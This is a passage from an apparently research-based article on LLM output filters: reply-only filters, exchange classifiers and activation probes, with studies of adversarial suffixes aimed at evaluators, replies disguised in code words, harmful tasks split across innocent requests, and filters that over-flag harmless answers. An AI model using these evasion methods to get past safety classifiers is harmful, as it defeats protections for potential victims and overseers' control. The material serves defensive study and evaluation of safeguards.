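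GPT-3.5 had written harmful replies to the disguised prompts, but it flagged nearly all of those replies when it was shown them without the prompts. Llama 2 caught just as many but flagged more harmless replies by mistake. The order of the question made a large difference for Llama 2. When the question came before the text, the model flagged 42% of its own harmless replies, including one that explained how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues concluded that asking the question first had primed the model to find harm.

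The experiment was small and fairly easy for the filters. Phute and colleagues picked explicitly harmful replies by hand, so there were few borderline cases to judge. One miss in 50 is also compatible with a true miss rate of around 10%. The prompts were designed only to make the first model comply, so the experiment didn't test the filter against a user who knew it was there and attacked it.

### Attacking the judge as well

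Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, added that attack and also varied what the evaluating model could read. One language model, the generator, answered the user. Another, the evaluator, classified the exchange as harmful or harmless from the prompt alone (an input filter), the reply alone (a reply-only filter), or both together (an exchange classifier).

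Brown and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions from a public collection called AdvBench and attached an adversarial suffix to each one. The suffix was a string of text that an automated search had found to make the generator comply. It raised the compliance rate in the formula from 4% to 95% for the open model Vicuna, and from 0% to 45% for Llama 2.

Adding an evaluator brought the success rate down to nearly zero in all three settings. The evaluators that read the prompt, including the suffix, did about as well as the one that didn't, so this part of the result isn't evidence that reading only the reply insulates a filter from prompt tricks. It does show that a suffix built to make one model answer a request doesn't automatically stop another from recognising the request as harmful.

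The settings gave different results when Brown and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make both the generator comply and the evaluator answer "harmless". The table below shows the results of the strongest version of this attack on an evaluator that read only the prompt. The last column gives the miss rate, which is the ratio of the two middle numbers.

| Evaluator | What it read | Generator complied | Attack succeeded overall | Miss rate |
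| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | prompt | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Vicuna | prompt and reply | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | prompt | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | prompt and reply | 28% | 15% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | prompt and reply | 43% | 10% | 23% |

The evaluators had been missing almost nothing, but under this attack Llama 2 missed everything when it read only the prompt. Including the reply helped, but the evaluator still read the attacker's text, which still made it less accurate. A suffix that has to work on two targets works less well on each, and Vicuna's compliance rate fell from 95% to 81% in one setting and 43% in the other.

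The table has no row for the reply-only evaluator because the attack doesn't apply to it. The attack repeatedly changes the suffix and keeps the changes that push the evaluator towards "harmless". A reply-only evaluator never receives the suffix, only the reply, which, Brown and colleagues write, "is not directly controlled by the adversary". The missing row doesn't show that a reply-only evaluator is safe from other attacks, and they went on to test an indirect one that works through the reply.

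Brown and colleagues describe their attacks as baselines and expect that stronger ones exist, so the exact percentages are less informative than the pattern, which follows from what each evaluator reads.

A filter that reads only the reply also avoids some false alarms, because it doesn't receive the suffixes and jailbreak templates that cause them. Brown and colleagues attached a suffix aimed at Vicuna to 100 harmless requests, and evaluators that read only the prompt flagged between 68% and 100% of them. Jailbreak templates also lead some input filters to flag a harmless recipe.

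### Enforcing a rule and writing a good one

A filter's insulation depends on where it sits and what it receives, while its accuracy depends on whether *f* separates harmful from harmless text correctly. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, make a similar distinction between enforcing a definition of unsafe text and having a good definition. If *D*\* is the set of replies that really are unsafe and *D* is the set that the developer's definition covers, a system can fail by producing a reply in *D* despite the rule, or by producing one in *D*\* that *D* leaves out.

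To study enforcement alone, Kim and colleagues chose an unambiguous rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three open models to follow it, and all three avoided the word on every ordinary test question, including questions about what you get by mixing red and blue. With adversarial suffixes attached to the questions, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Training on examples of such suffixes helped until the researchers searched for new ones.

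Defences on the prompt side did little better. One paraphrased every prompt before the model read it, one showed the model examples of refusals, and one measured whether the prompt looked like natural text. Against attacks tailored to each defence, the best defence succeeded 37.5% of the time, and several fell to zero. Checking the finished reply for the word "purple" enforces this rule perfectly, regardless of the prompt.

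Kim and colleagues suggest that prompt-side defences will always have this weakness because they must rely on a stand-in for harm, such as odd wording, and an attacker can look for prompts where the stand-in does not match the harm. A reply filter checks the text that the rule is about. This suits policies such as the ban on harassing messages, where the message itself is the harm. Kim and colleagues deliberately consider only text that is harmful whatever the prompt was, and acknowledge that in general the prompt can matter.

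In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next round. Most defences looked strong at first. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model failed in round 39, earlier than any other defence tested. The best set of instructions to the model lasted until round 277. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no leaks in three runs of 500 rounds, or 15,000 attacks.

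When Deep and colleagues removed the reply filter but kept all their other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked some information, though none revealed a full secret. They attribute the reply filter's record partly to its insulation from prompts, which cannot "persuade" a check for matching text. They add that the filter only has to look for a short list of secrets, even though attackers can ask for them in endless ways.

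The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because both the filter and the program that counted leaks searched for exact matches. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter without being counted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products. Still, the experiment shows that hundreds of rounds of pressure on the model had no effect on the check that followed it.

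Most policies also can't be reduced to a short list. A developer can list the passwords in a system prompt but not every message that would harass Alex. Without such a list, *f* has to be a trained classifier or a language model that generalises from examples, and its errors can be large.

### Insulated filters that miss a lot

In the study by Brown and colleagues, the commercial moderation services read only Vicuna's replies to the suffixed prompts, so they were as well insulated from the suffixes as the other reply-only evaluators. The attack success rate was 95% with no defense, 86% with OpenAI's service, 60% with Perspective, 56% with Microsoft's Azure and 0% when Vicuna judged its own replies. OpenAI's service therefore missed about 91% of the attacks that succeeded without a defense.

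These miss rates are probably too high. Brown and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a set of refusal phrases, so a rambling but harmless answer counted as a successful attack, and a filter that passed it was scored as having missed one. The services also applied their vendors' policies, which AdvBench wasn't written to match. But the differences between the miss rates are too large for the counting rule to explain, because all the evaluators judged Vicuna's replies under the same rule.

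*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reported a similar result when OpenAI's classifier checked the prompt and the reply separately. One automated attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, still succeeded more than half the time. The classifier also increased refusals on XSTest, a test for models that refuse too readily.

Newer open models are better but far from perfect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guard models on several collections of harmful and harmless replies. Its own model, which labels replies without reasoning first, averaged 77.3 out of 100 over all the replies and 79.7 on the text-only ones. Guards that reason before they answer scored slightly lower overall. On this evidence, the harder problem for an output filter is often recognising harm in text it can already read.

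An overly broad definition causes the opposite error. Kim and colleagues took the classifier that HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, uses to grade attacks, and ran it as an output filter on answers to SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. It rejected 64.3% of them, even though no user had tried to trick the model. The same paper shows how a benchmark can hide such problems. When they filtered replies with Perspective and then measured toxicity with Perspective, the toxicity of five models fell from between 32% and 92% to exactly zero. That result was certain in advance and doesn't show whether Perspective's definition of toxicity is a good one.

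### New disguises, familiar replies

Insulating a filter from the prompt can still improve its accuracy indirectly, because prompts vary more than the replies they are meant to extract. An attacker can keep inventing new ways to disguise a request, but a synthesis route for a nerve agent looks much the same whichever prompt produced it.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of this when they tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 held-out jailbreak prompts that used unfamiliar techniques. The output classifier, which reads only the reply, did better on these than on familiar jailbreaks, although one would expect any classifier to do worse. The researchers offer two explanations. The techniques were new to the input classifier, but the replies they led to were not necessarily new to the output classifier. Many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also seemed to damage the model's ability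 to write a sensible answer, and the garbled replies may have looked suspicious. The second explanation is less reassuring, because this advantage would disappear once attackers found disguises that left the model's abilities intact.

The same system uses an input filter to protect the reply-only one. Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise asked for a reply that nobody could understand without the prompt. A prompt can affect a reply-only filter only by changing the reply, which is what these prompts try to do. Attackers later found enough ways to do this that Cunningham and colleagues gave the output filter the prompt as well.

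### Measuring the miss rate fairly

To estimate a miss rate, you have to decide which replies are harmful, which is hard. In the tests reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the language model that graded the replies refused to grade 240 of 8,003, and these were concentrated among the successful attacks. Under one type of attack, it refused to grade 197 replies, 152 of which were real breaches. Excluding the replies it refused to grade would have hidden some of the worst failures.

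The choice of test material can also mislead. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested how well a simple score based on the prompt alone could predict whether people had labelled the reply safe or unsafe. Across two large collections of replies, the score reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unsafe replies mostly follow dangerous questions, so recognising a dangerous question is enough to get many labels right.

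A reply-only filter can also take the shortcut of judging by topic, because a reply usually reveals what the question was about. It may then score well on a test by flagging every reply about explosives, even those that explain how to store fireworks safely. To rule this out, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe reply. The prompt-only score fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. A simple classifier trained on the replies scored 0.63 to 0.70 on one collection and 0.73 to 0.84 on the other, while reply length alone scored 0.53 and 0.60.

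These classifiers were deliberately basic, and a purpose-built guard model should do better. But output filters increasingly face the same difficulty. A model trained to give safe completions often answers a dangerous question with a careful general explanation, so the filter has to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones on the same subject. When Kadadekar set one of the simple scores to let through about 5% of the unsafe replies in the second collection, it accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones.

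## When can a prompt still mislead a filter that reads only the reply?

A prompt can still mislead a reply-only filter because it influences the reply that the filter reads. A user can ask for a particular format, vocabulary or length, and a helpful model will usually comply. The filter then has to classify the reply without the user's request, and sometimes the reply alone doesn't contain enough information to classify it correctly.

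### Text that is aimed at the filter

If the user who wanted to harass Alex had asked for the whole scene instead of only the message, the filter might have classified the reply as a play and passed it, although he could still have copied the hostile lines and sent them. A real playwright would get the same scene, so the filter can't use the stage directions to determine whether the user is writing a play or disguising harassment.

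A prompt can also make the chatbot include text in its reply that is meant only to influence the filter. If the filter is a language model, this is a form of prompt injection. Brown and colleagues found that this indirect route is possible in principle, though "finicky in practice". One difficulty is that the attacker must get the chatbot to produce both the harmful content and the text meant for the filter.

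### One sentence, two readers

Suppose a chatbot tells two users, "Yes, she leaves by the side gate at four." One is a mother who uploaded a letter from her daughter's school and asked where to pick her up. The other pasted in weeks of a woman's social media posts and asked whether they reveal when she leaves work alone. The same reply is harmless to the mother but could help the stalker attack the woman.

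Because the two replies are identical, a reply-only filter has to pass both or block both. Let π be the share of replies with this wording that go to a dangerous user. A filter that always passes them is wrong in a share π of cases, and one that always blocks them is wrong in a share 1 − π. The lowest error rate that any reply-only filter can reach on this sentence is therefore

min(π, 1 − π)

If 2 in 1,000 such replies went to stalkers, a filter that passed them all would make 2 misses, and one that blocked them all would raise 998 false alarms. Blocking would make sense only if the developer considered one miss worse than 499 false alarms. A larger filter or better training data wouldn't change these numbers, because the missing information is in the question.

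Neither user needed a jailbreak. The stalker asked an ordinary question, but the language model could read the posts he had pasted in and should have refused to answer. The reply-only filter can't correct that mistake because it doesn't see the posts.

Short replies have this problem most often because they leave the most unsaid. A filter may judge them by whatever it associates with the words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) studied this in language models acting as moderators. It collected harmless online comments of fewer than ten words that contained no offensive terms but that the models had labelled toxic. It then asked each model to describe the most likely speaker and situation behind each comment, to find out which topics the model associated with harm. The collection contains only errors, so it doesn't show how common they are.

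### When missing context makes a filter too strict

A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, because a patient has taken too many tablets. The reply gives a dose, some symptoms and the time within which treatment works. A reply-only filter can't distinguish this from an answer to someone planning an overdose. If the developer lowers the threshold for blocking to protect that person, the nurse may get a refusal when she urgently needs the information.

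Fiction and quotation cause similar errors. If a user asks for a translation of a hateful speech, perhaps for a history lesson, the reply may contain only the translated speech, with nothing to show that it is a quotation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) had a version of this problem when it used word lists to search users' messages for abuse. A rule for long messages, which handled pasted books, fiction and code, removed between 21.5% and 24.9% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content. A trained classifier should recognise a novel more reliably than a word list does, but it still needs enough of the text to do so.

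Some harmless replies contain alarming words because they warn against something. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), which compares the risk in prompts with the risk in the replies to them, notes that classifiers for replies may need adjusting for refusals, safety advice and educational explanations. Refusals have a fairly simple remedy. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that detects them as a separate task, so that a detected refusal can overrule a verdict of "unsafe". This works because the classifier can recognise a refusal from the reply alone, which it can't do for a user's reason for asking, such as a nurse's.

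### Replies that make sense only with the prompt

The reply to the stalker was ambiguous by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately ask for a reply that is unclear to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that attackers had got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers in further testing. Some got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others got past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions replies that referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Someone who reads only the reply sees a text about cooking, but the user knows what each word stands for.

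Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised replies can be understood without the prompt, such as those in standard encodings that a capable filter could recognise and decode. More training can help a reply-only filter catch these. It helps much less when the key to the disguise is in the prompt, which is why Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers.

Disguising an answer also makes it worse. To measure this cost, Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. They applied two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply:

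| Condition | Correct answers | Share of above-chance performance kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No manipulation | 74.2% | 100% |
| One attack | 32.3% | 15% |
| Another attack | 49% | 49% |

The last column adjusts for guessing, which scores about 25% on a test with four options. Under the more damaging attack the model did little better than chance, so an attacker who got past the filters would have received mostly wrong answers. The figures measure how much accuracy the model loses under this general kind of manipulation. They don't cover disguises that depend on the prompt, which a reply-only filter is least able to detect, because neither attack used one.

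Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between 32.3% and 49% because it shows that some disguises damage the model's answers less than others. Attackers can probably find methods that do even less damage, though two attacks are too few to show how small it could become. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on this damage as an extra layer of protection.

### Could a perfect filter see through every disguise?

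Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that it couldn't, if it judges replies by their meaning and sees nothing else. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting *g* to its answer when the user asks for it. A cipher is one example.
- The filter doesn't know which rewriting the user has asked for and can undo.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any rewritten version that the user can turn back into the original.

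Suppose the filter allows some texts and forbids others. Take an allowed text *a* and a forbidden text *b*. There is always some reversible rewriting *g* that turns *b* into *a*, for instance one that swaps the two and leaves every other text alone:

*g*(*b*) = *a*, so *g*⁻¹(*a*) = *b*

A user who asked for *g* and receives *a* can recover *b*, so *a* should be forbidden under the third assumption. The same argument applies to every allowed text, so a filter can rule out this kind of recovery only by forbidding everything. The only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing.

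The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the demand for certainty. "Boil the pasta for nine minutes" could be a coded message, but it almost never is, and a filter that works with probabilities can let it through. The swap in the proof is also useless to a real attacker, who would already need to have *b* to specify it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers generally don't know which texts a filter allows, so an attacker would need a rewriting that works without that knowledge. Ordinary ciphers do, but their output looks like gibberish, which a developer can choose to block. Disguises that read like normal language are harder to deal with.

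Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) revised the paper as *Position*, adding an example in which GPT-4 Turbo exchanged encrypted messages with a user and returned unsafe replies that other models didn't recognise as harmful. They concede that they focused on worst cases, and that AI developers may be content with test results instead of guarantees. The theorem doesn't apply to filters that read the prompt as well as the reply, a limitation stated in both versions of the paper.

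Two other theoretical limits remain even when the filter reads the prompt. One concerns replies that contain computer code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is also hard on real computers.

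The other limit comes from Ball and colleagues, who proved a theorem about output filters alongside their result for input filters. For any language model *M*, there is a model *M*′ of similar speed, and a standard of harm, for which two things are true:

- The outputs of *M*′ are harmful by that standard.
- No efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of *M*, even if it reads the prompt and runs for longer than the model.

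Like the result for input filters, this theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it also assumes that the filter can't consult the standard of harm directly. It therefore doesn't cover a harassing message, which a filter can recognise from the words. Ball and colleagues have in mind texts whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that saves money by subtly steering the company away from certain groups of clients. As with their other theorems, the proof shows only that such cases can exist, and here it constructs the standard of harm as well as the model.

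### Harm spread over several innocent replies

A filter can judge every reply correctly and still let a user obtain something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call requests that exploit this "mosaic prompts". They describe a harmful text *w* as a set of parts *e* and a structure *S* that fits them together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

One example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. Many of its functions also appear in legitimate software, so a user could request each one in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. The filter checks each function but never the complete program, which exists only on the user's computer. Its verdicts on the individual functions are correct, so the developer can't fix the problem by making the filter more accurate.

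This argument applies both to filters that search for fixed patterns and to those that judge meaning. Any text can be split into parts that a useful chatbot must be able to write, down to single letters if necessary. Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two different replies. Each reply can still convey one bit, a 0 or a 1, so with enough conversations a user could in theory extract any text.

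The argument doesn't show how much help an attacker gets. The user has to know the structure *S* and which parts to ask for, and someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters already has that text. The danger is greatest when the user understands the overall plan but lacks the expertise for some steps. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case.

People also split up tasks outside the laboratory. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite the man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, he asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question no reasonable filter would block. He did not ask it how to build a bomb.

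### How much the pieces give away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, set out to measure how much a user can learn from replies that are each acceptable. They used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry with a bearing on weapons. A small language model played the attacker and put related, less suspicious questions to a larger model. Llama Guard 3 checked both the prompts and the replies. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability it gives afterwards. The leakage is

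*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀ is 9 whether an attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009. The formula multiplies the ratio's logarithm by *p*₁ to give the first change more weight, because the attacker has learned something useful in that case but still doesn't know the answer in the second.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 when it split the questions up and 0.43 when it used an automated jailbreak. The filters also flagged fewer exchanges when the questions were split up, an average of 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15. Most of these attacks were probably never flagged, even though an attack typically consisted of six exchanges. The advantage of splitting questions up was less clear in chemistry, where the difference in leakage for Mistral could have been due to chance.

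According to the same paper, output filters could still greatly limit ordinary jailbreaks, including those that build up over several messages, because these have to end in a forbidden reply.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used harder questions, which weak models mostly got wrong and well-guarded models refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the 50 biology questions. When a weak model split up the questions, asked GPT-5 each part and combined the replies, it got 50.6% right. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous procedure.

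Llama Guard 3 had difficulty distinguishing parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models normally answer. It reached an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than chance, and further training on similar examples raised this to 0.76. The test used prompts, not replies, but a filter that reads single replies has the same difficulty because it also receives only one part at a time.

In practice, the parts are often less innocent than the theory assumes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, generated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests to an AI agent. They compared monitors at settings that flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations:

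| What the monitor read | Harmful conversations flagged | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent's current message | 78.4% | 0.904 |
| The whole conversation so far | 94.3% | 0.952 |

Both monitors had to judge the agent's current action, so the difference comes mainly from what they could read. The extra context eliminated almost three quarters of the misses. Still, the monitor that read single messages caught most of the harmful conversations, because the agent often did something recognisably harmful along the way. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and also served as the monitor, so results on real conversations could differ. All the requests came in one conversation. If a user spread them over several, even the monitor with more context would miss the connection between them unless the provider reviewed the conversations together.

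### What a guarantee would cost

A developer who wanted a guarantee could limit the total leakage instead of judging each reply as safe or unsafe. Glukhov, Han and colleagues show that if no single reply can leak more than ε, then *k* replies can leak at most *k*ε, plus an amount that depends on how the replies relate to one another. One way to stay within the limit is to withhold replies at random. The system returns the real reply with probability

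*t* = ε / (largest possible leakage from one reply)

and otherwise returns nothing. If the largest possible leakage is already below ε, it always returns the reply.

Suppose the developer allows a total leakage of 0.5 over 20 replies, which is ε = 0.025 per reply, ignoring the extra amount. If one reply could leak as much as 0.25, then *t* is 0.1, and the user receives nothing nine times out of ten. The system can't tell who is asking, so a student with a legitimate question on the same subject also loses nine replies in ten. Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that other methods with such a guarantee also limit what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden subject.

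## What changes when the output filter also sees the prompt or the model's internal state?

A reply-only filter has to treat the mother and the stalker alike, because both get the same sentence about the side gate. An exchange classifier also receives what each of them asked, so it can pass the sentence to the mother and block it for the stalker. Its output *f*(*c*, *x*, *y*) can differ between the two even though *y* is identical, so the minimum error rate of min(π, 1 − π) no longer applies.

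An output filter that sees the prompt can be influenced directly by prompt tricks, because the user writes the prompt. It can also learn to judge the question and ignore the answer, which would make it little more than an input filter that runs later.

### How an exchange classifier works

The version that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic works in three steps:

1. When the prompt arrives, the classifier scores it before the model has written anything, as an input filter would.
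2. As the model writes, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches. After each batch it scores the reply so far, with the whole conversation in view.
3. If any of these scores crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply.

The classifier computes *f*(*c*, *x*) and then *f*(*c*, *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ) as *t* grows, where *y*₁…*y*ₜ are the first *t* tokens of the reply. Rereading a long conversation for each batch of tokens would take a lot of computation, so the classifier stores its calculations for the text it has already read and processes only the new tokens.

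Cunningham and colleagues expected that showing the output filter the prompt would help with both weaknesses of the earlier pair of filters. When a user scatters a harmful request through a longer text, the model often has to reassemble it as it starts to answer, and the result tends to look like the codes the classifier has learned to block. When the reply is disguised, the prompt usually contains the key to decoding it. They used their existing input classifier unchanged because it worked well on whole exchanges.

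### Thirteen failures against two

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues offered outsiders bounties for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

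The earlier design, which used an input filter and a reply-only filter, had 13 serious failures in 695,000 red-teaming queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate, but needed about 50% more computation. Four of the attacks on the earlier design were universal, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one universal attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

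These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.54%. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.54% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and the expected number would be 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

P(*X* ≤ 2) = 0.7546¹⁵ + 15 × 0.2454 × 0.7546¹⁴ + 105 × 0.2454² × 0.7546¹³

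≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249

If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur by chance about one time in four. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If one person found a weakness and submitted several versions of the attack, such a split could be even more likely by chance. The comparison of hours is weaker evidence still, because the 100-hour figure comes from a single case.

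The exchange classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was also a larger model than the one that checked replies in the earlier design, so some or all of the improvement could have come from using a more capable model. A cleaner test would have given the same classifier the replies with and without the prompts. The systems also guarded different models: Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this difference mattered much, because previous work had found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

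The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the earlier pair, so it didn't do better simply by being stricter. But the argument about disguised replies is still the best reason to expect an improvement. The red-teaming result is consistent with that argument but too small to establish it.

### A filter that judged the question

A filter that receives both the prompt and the reply can still base its verdict almost entirely on the prompt. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in their own filter, a small downloadable model built as a companion to the input classifier HaloGuard 1.0. The filter reads the prompt and then estimates, at each token of the reply, the probability that the reply so far is unsafe.

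Lenin and colleagues tested an early version on 332 matched pairs. Each pair consisted of two replies to the same prompt, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. These were the results:

| Which replies the filter flagged | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

A filter that used only the prompt would have to give both replies the same verdict, and this one did so in about 86% of pairs. Lenin and colleagues also cite the last row, arguing that a filter reading the replies would sometimes get a pair backwards. That argument is weak, because a perfect filter would never do so either. The replies also had some influence, since the verdicts differed in the other 13.9% of pairs.

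The timing of the flags is better evidence of the prompt's influence than identical verdicts are. The two replies in a pair share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a filter that judged by topic would often treat them alike too. On the harmful replies, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began. In an intermediate version of the filter, 37.4% of the false positives occurred within the first three tokens of the reply. At the first token, that version gave a score of 0.59 to replies it would wrongly flag and 0.24 to those it wouldn't. A reply has almost no content after one token, so the difference must come from the prompt.

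The cause was the training data. Of the 144,721 harmful replies in the original training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. The filter therefore had to learn to output "unsafe" before it had read any of the answer, and the only way to do that was to guess from the question. At the first token,

P(unsafe | *x*, *y*₁) ≈ P(unsafe | *x*)

The right-hand side is roughly how often such prompts led to harmful replies in the training data. The system never withdraws a flag, so an early estimate above the threshold flags the whole reply.

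Judging an answer by its prompt causes errors where an output filter should be most useful. The filter blocks a careful, general answer to a risky question, which undoes the benefit of training models to give safe completions. It may also pass a harmful answer because the question looked innocent.

A reply-only filter can't have this fault because it computes *f*(*y*) and has no question to judge. The two replies in a matched pair are just two different texts to it. It can still judge a reply by its topic, as the earlier tests of basic classifiers suggest. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guard models can also learn shortcuts from the reply's wording when certain phrases nearly always appear with one label in the training data.

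Anthropic's exchange classifier could have the same fault as HaloGuard 2.0, since it began as a classifier for prompts. The red-teaming wouldn't have revealed this, because testers who ask only forbidden questions can't tell whether the filter blocked them for the question or for the answer. A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic wouldn't rule it out either, because most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons. The distinction hardly matters under a policy that forbids the question itself, but a filter with this fault could block a biology student whose question sounds alarming even though the answer is in standard textbooks.

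### Teaching the filter to read the reply

To correct the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues created a second training set of 106,043 replies, based on the first version's mistakes. Each safe reply has a harmful counterpart that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length, but gives practical help with something harmful. The filter can't tell the two apart from the prompt, so it has to use the reply. About half of the harmful replies also begin with harmless text, such as a caveat or an overview, so their correct label at the first token is "safe".

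The harmful counterparts were essential. In an earlier experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harmful replies that the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

Which model writes the training replies also matters. In one early version of the training set, different language models wrote the safe and the harmful replies. The filter's accuracy on held-out matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the filter had partly learned to recognise each model's style. High accuracy on matched pairs can therefore reflect differences in style rather than harm. In the final set, one model writes both replies in a pair.

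The researchers trained a copy of the original filter on the new set, then averaged its weights with the original's. The copy was better at reading replies, but its scores were bunched together, so no single threshold separated safe from harmful as well as before. Averaging fixed this but undid some of the correction. In one round of experiments, using the copy alone instead of the average raised detection of harm that starts mid-reply from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered the benchmark score from 81.0 to 76.3. The released filter is an equal average, so it probably retains part of the shortcut.

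The filter's benchmark score is an F1, which combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of flags that are correct. The average over the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains came on two benchmarks made up mostly of safe replies. On WildGuardTest, one of the two, the share of safe replies wrongly flagged fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the share of harmful replies missed rose slightly, to 30.1%.

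The real improvement may be smaller than these figures. Lenin and colleagues kept the benchmark texts out of the training data, but they chose that data partly by studying the filter's errors on the same six benchmarks.

### What an activation probe computes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The activations depend on everything the model has read and written so far, and the model uses them to choose the next token. An activation probe takes them as input.

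Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which is the simplest kind. At token *t* it computes a raw score

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

where *ψ*ₜ is the combined list of activations from all the layers, *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A standard function, σ, then converts the score into a probability:

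P(harmful) = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95 and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Training adjusts *W* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged.

A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless text. To prevent false alarms from such spikes, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over the last *M* tokens, with *M* = 16:

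z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. Without averaging, the one token would have produced a probability of over 0.99. In use, the probe keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually lose weight, because this requires storing only one number.

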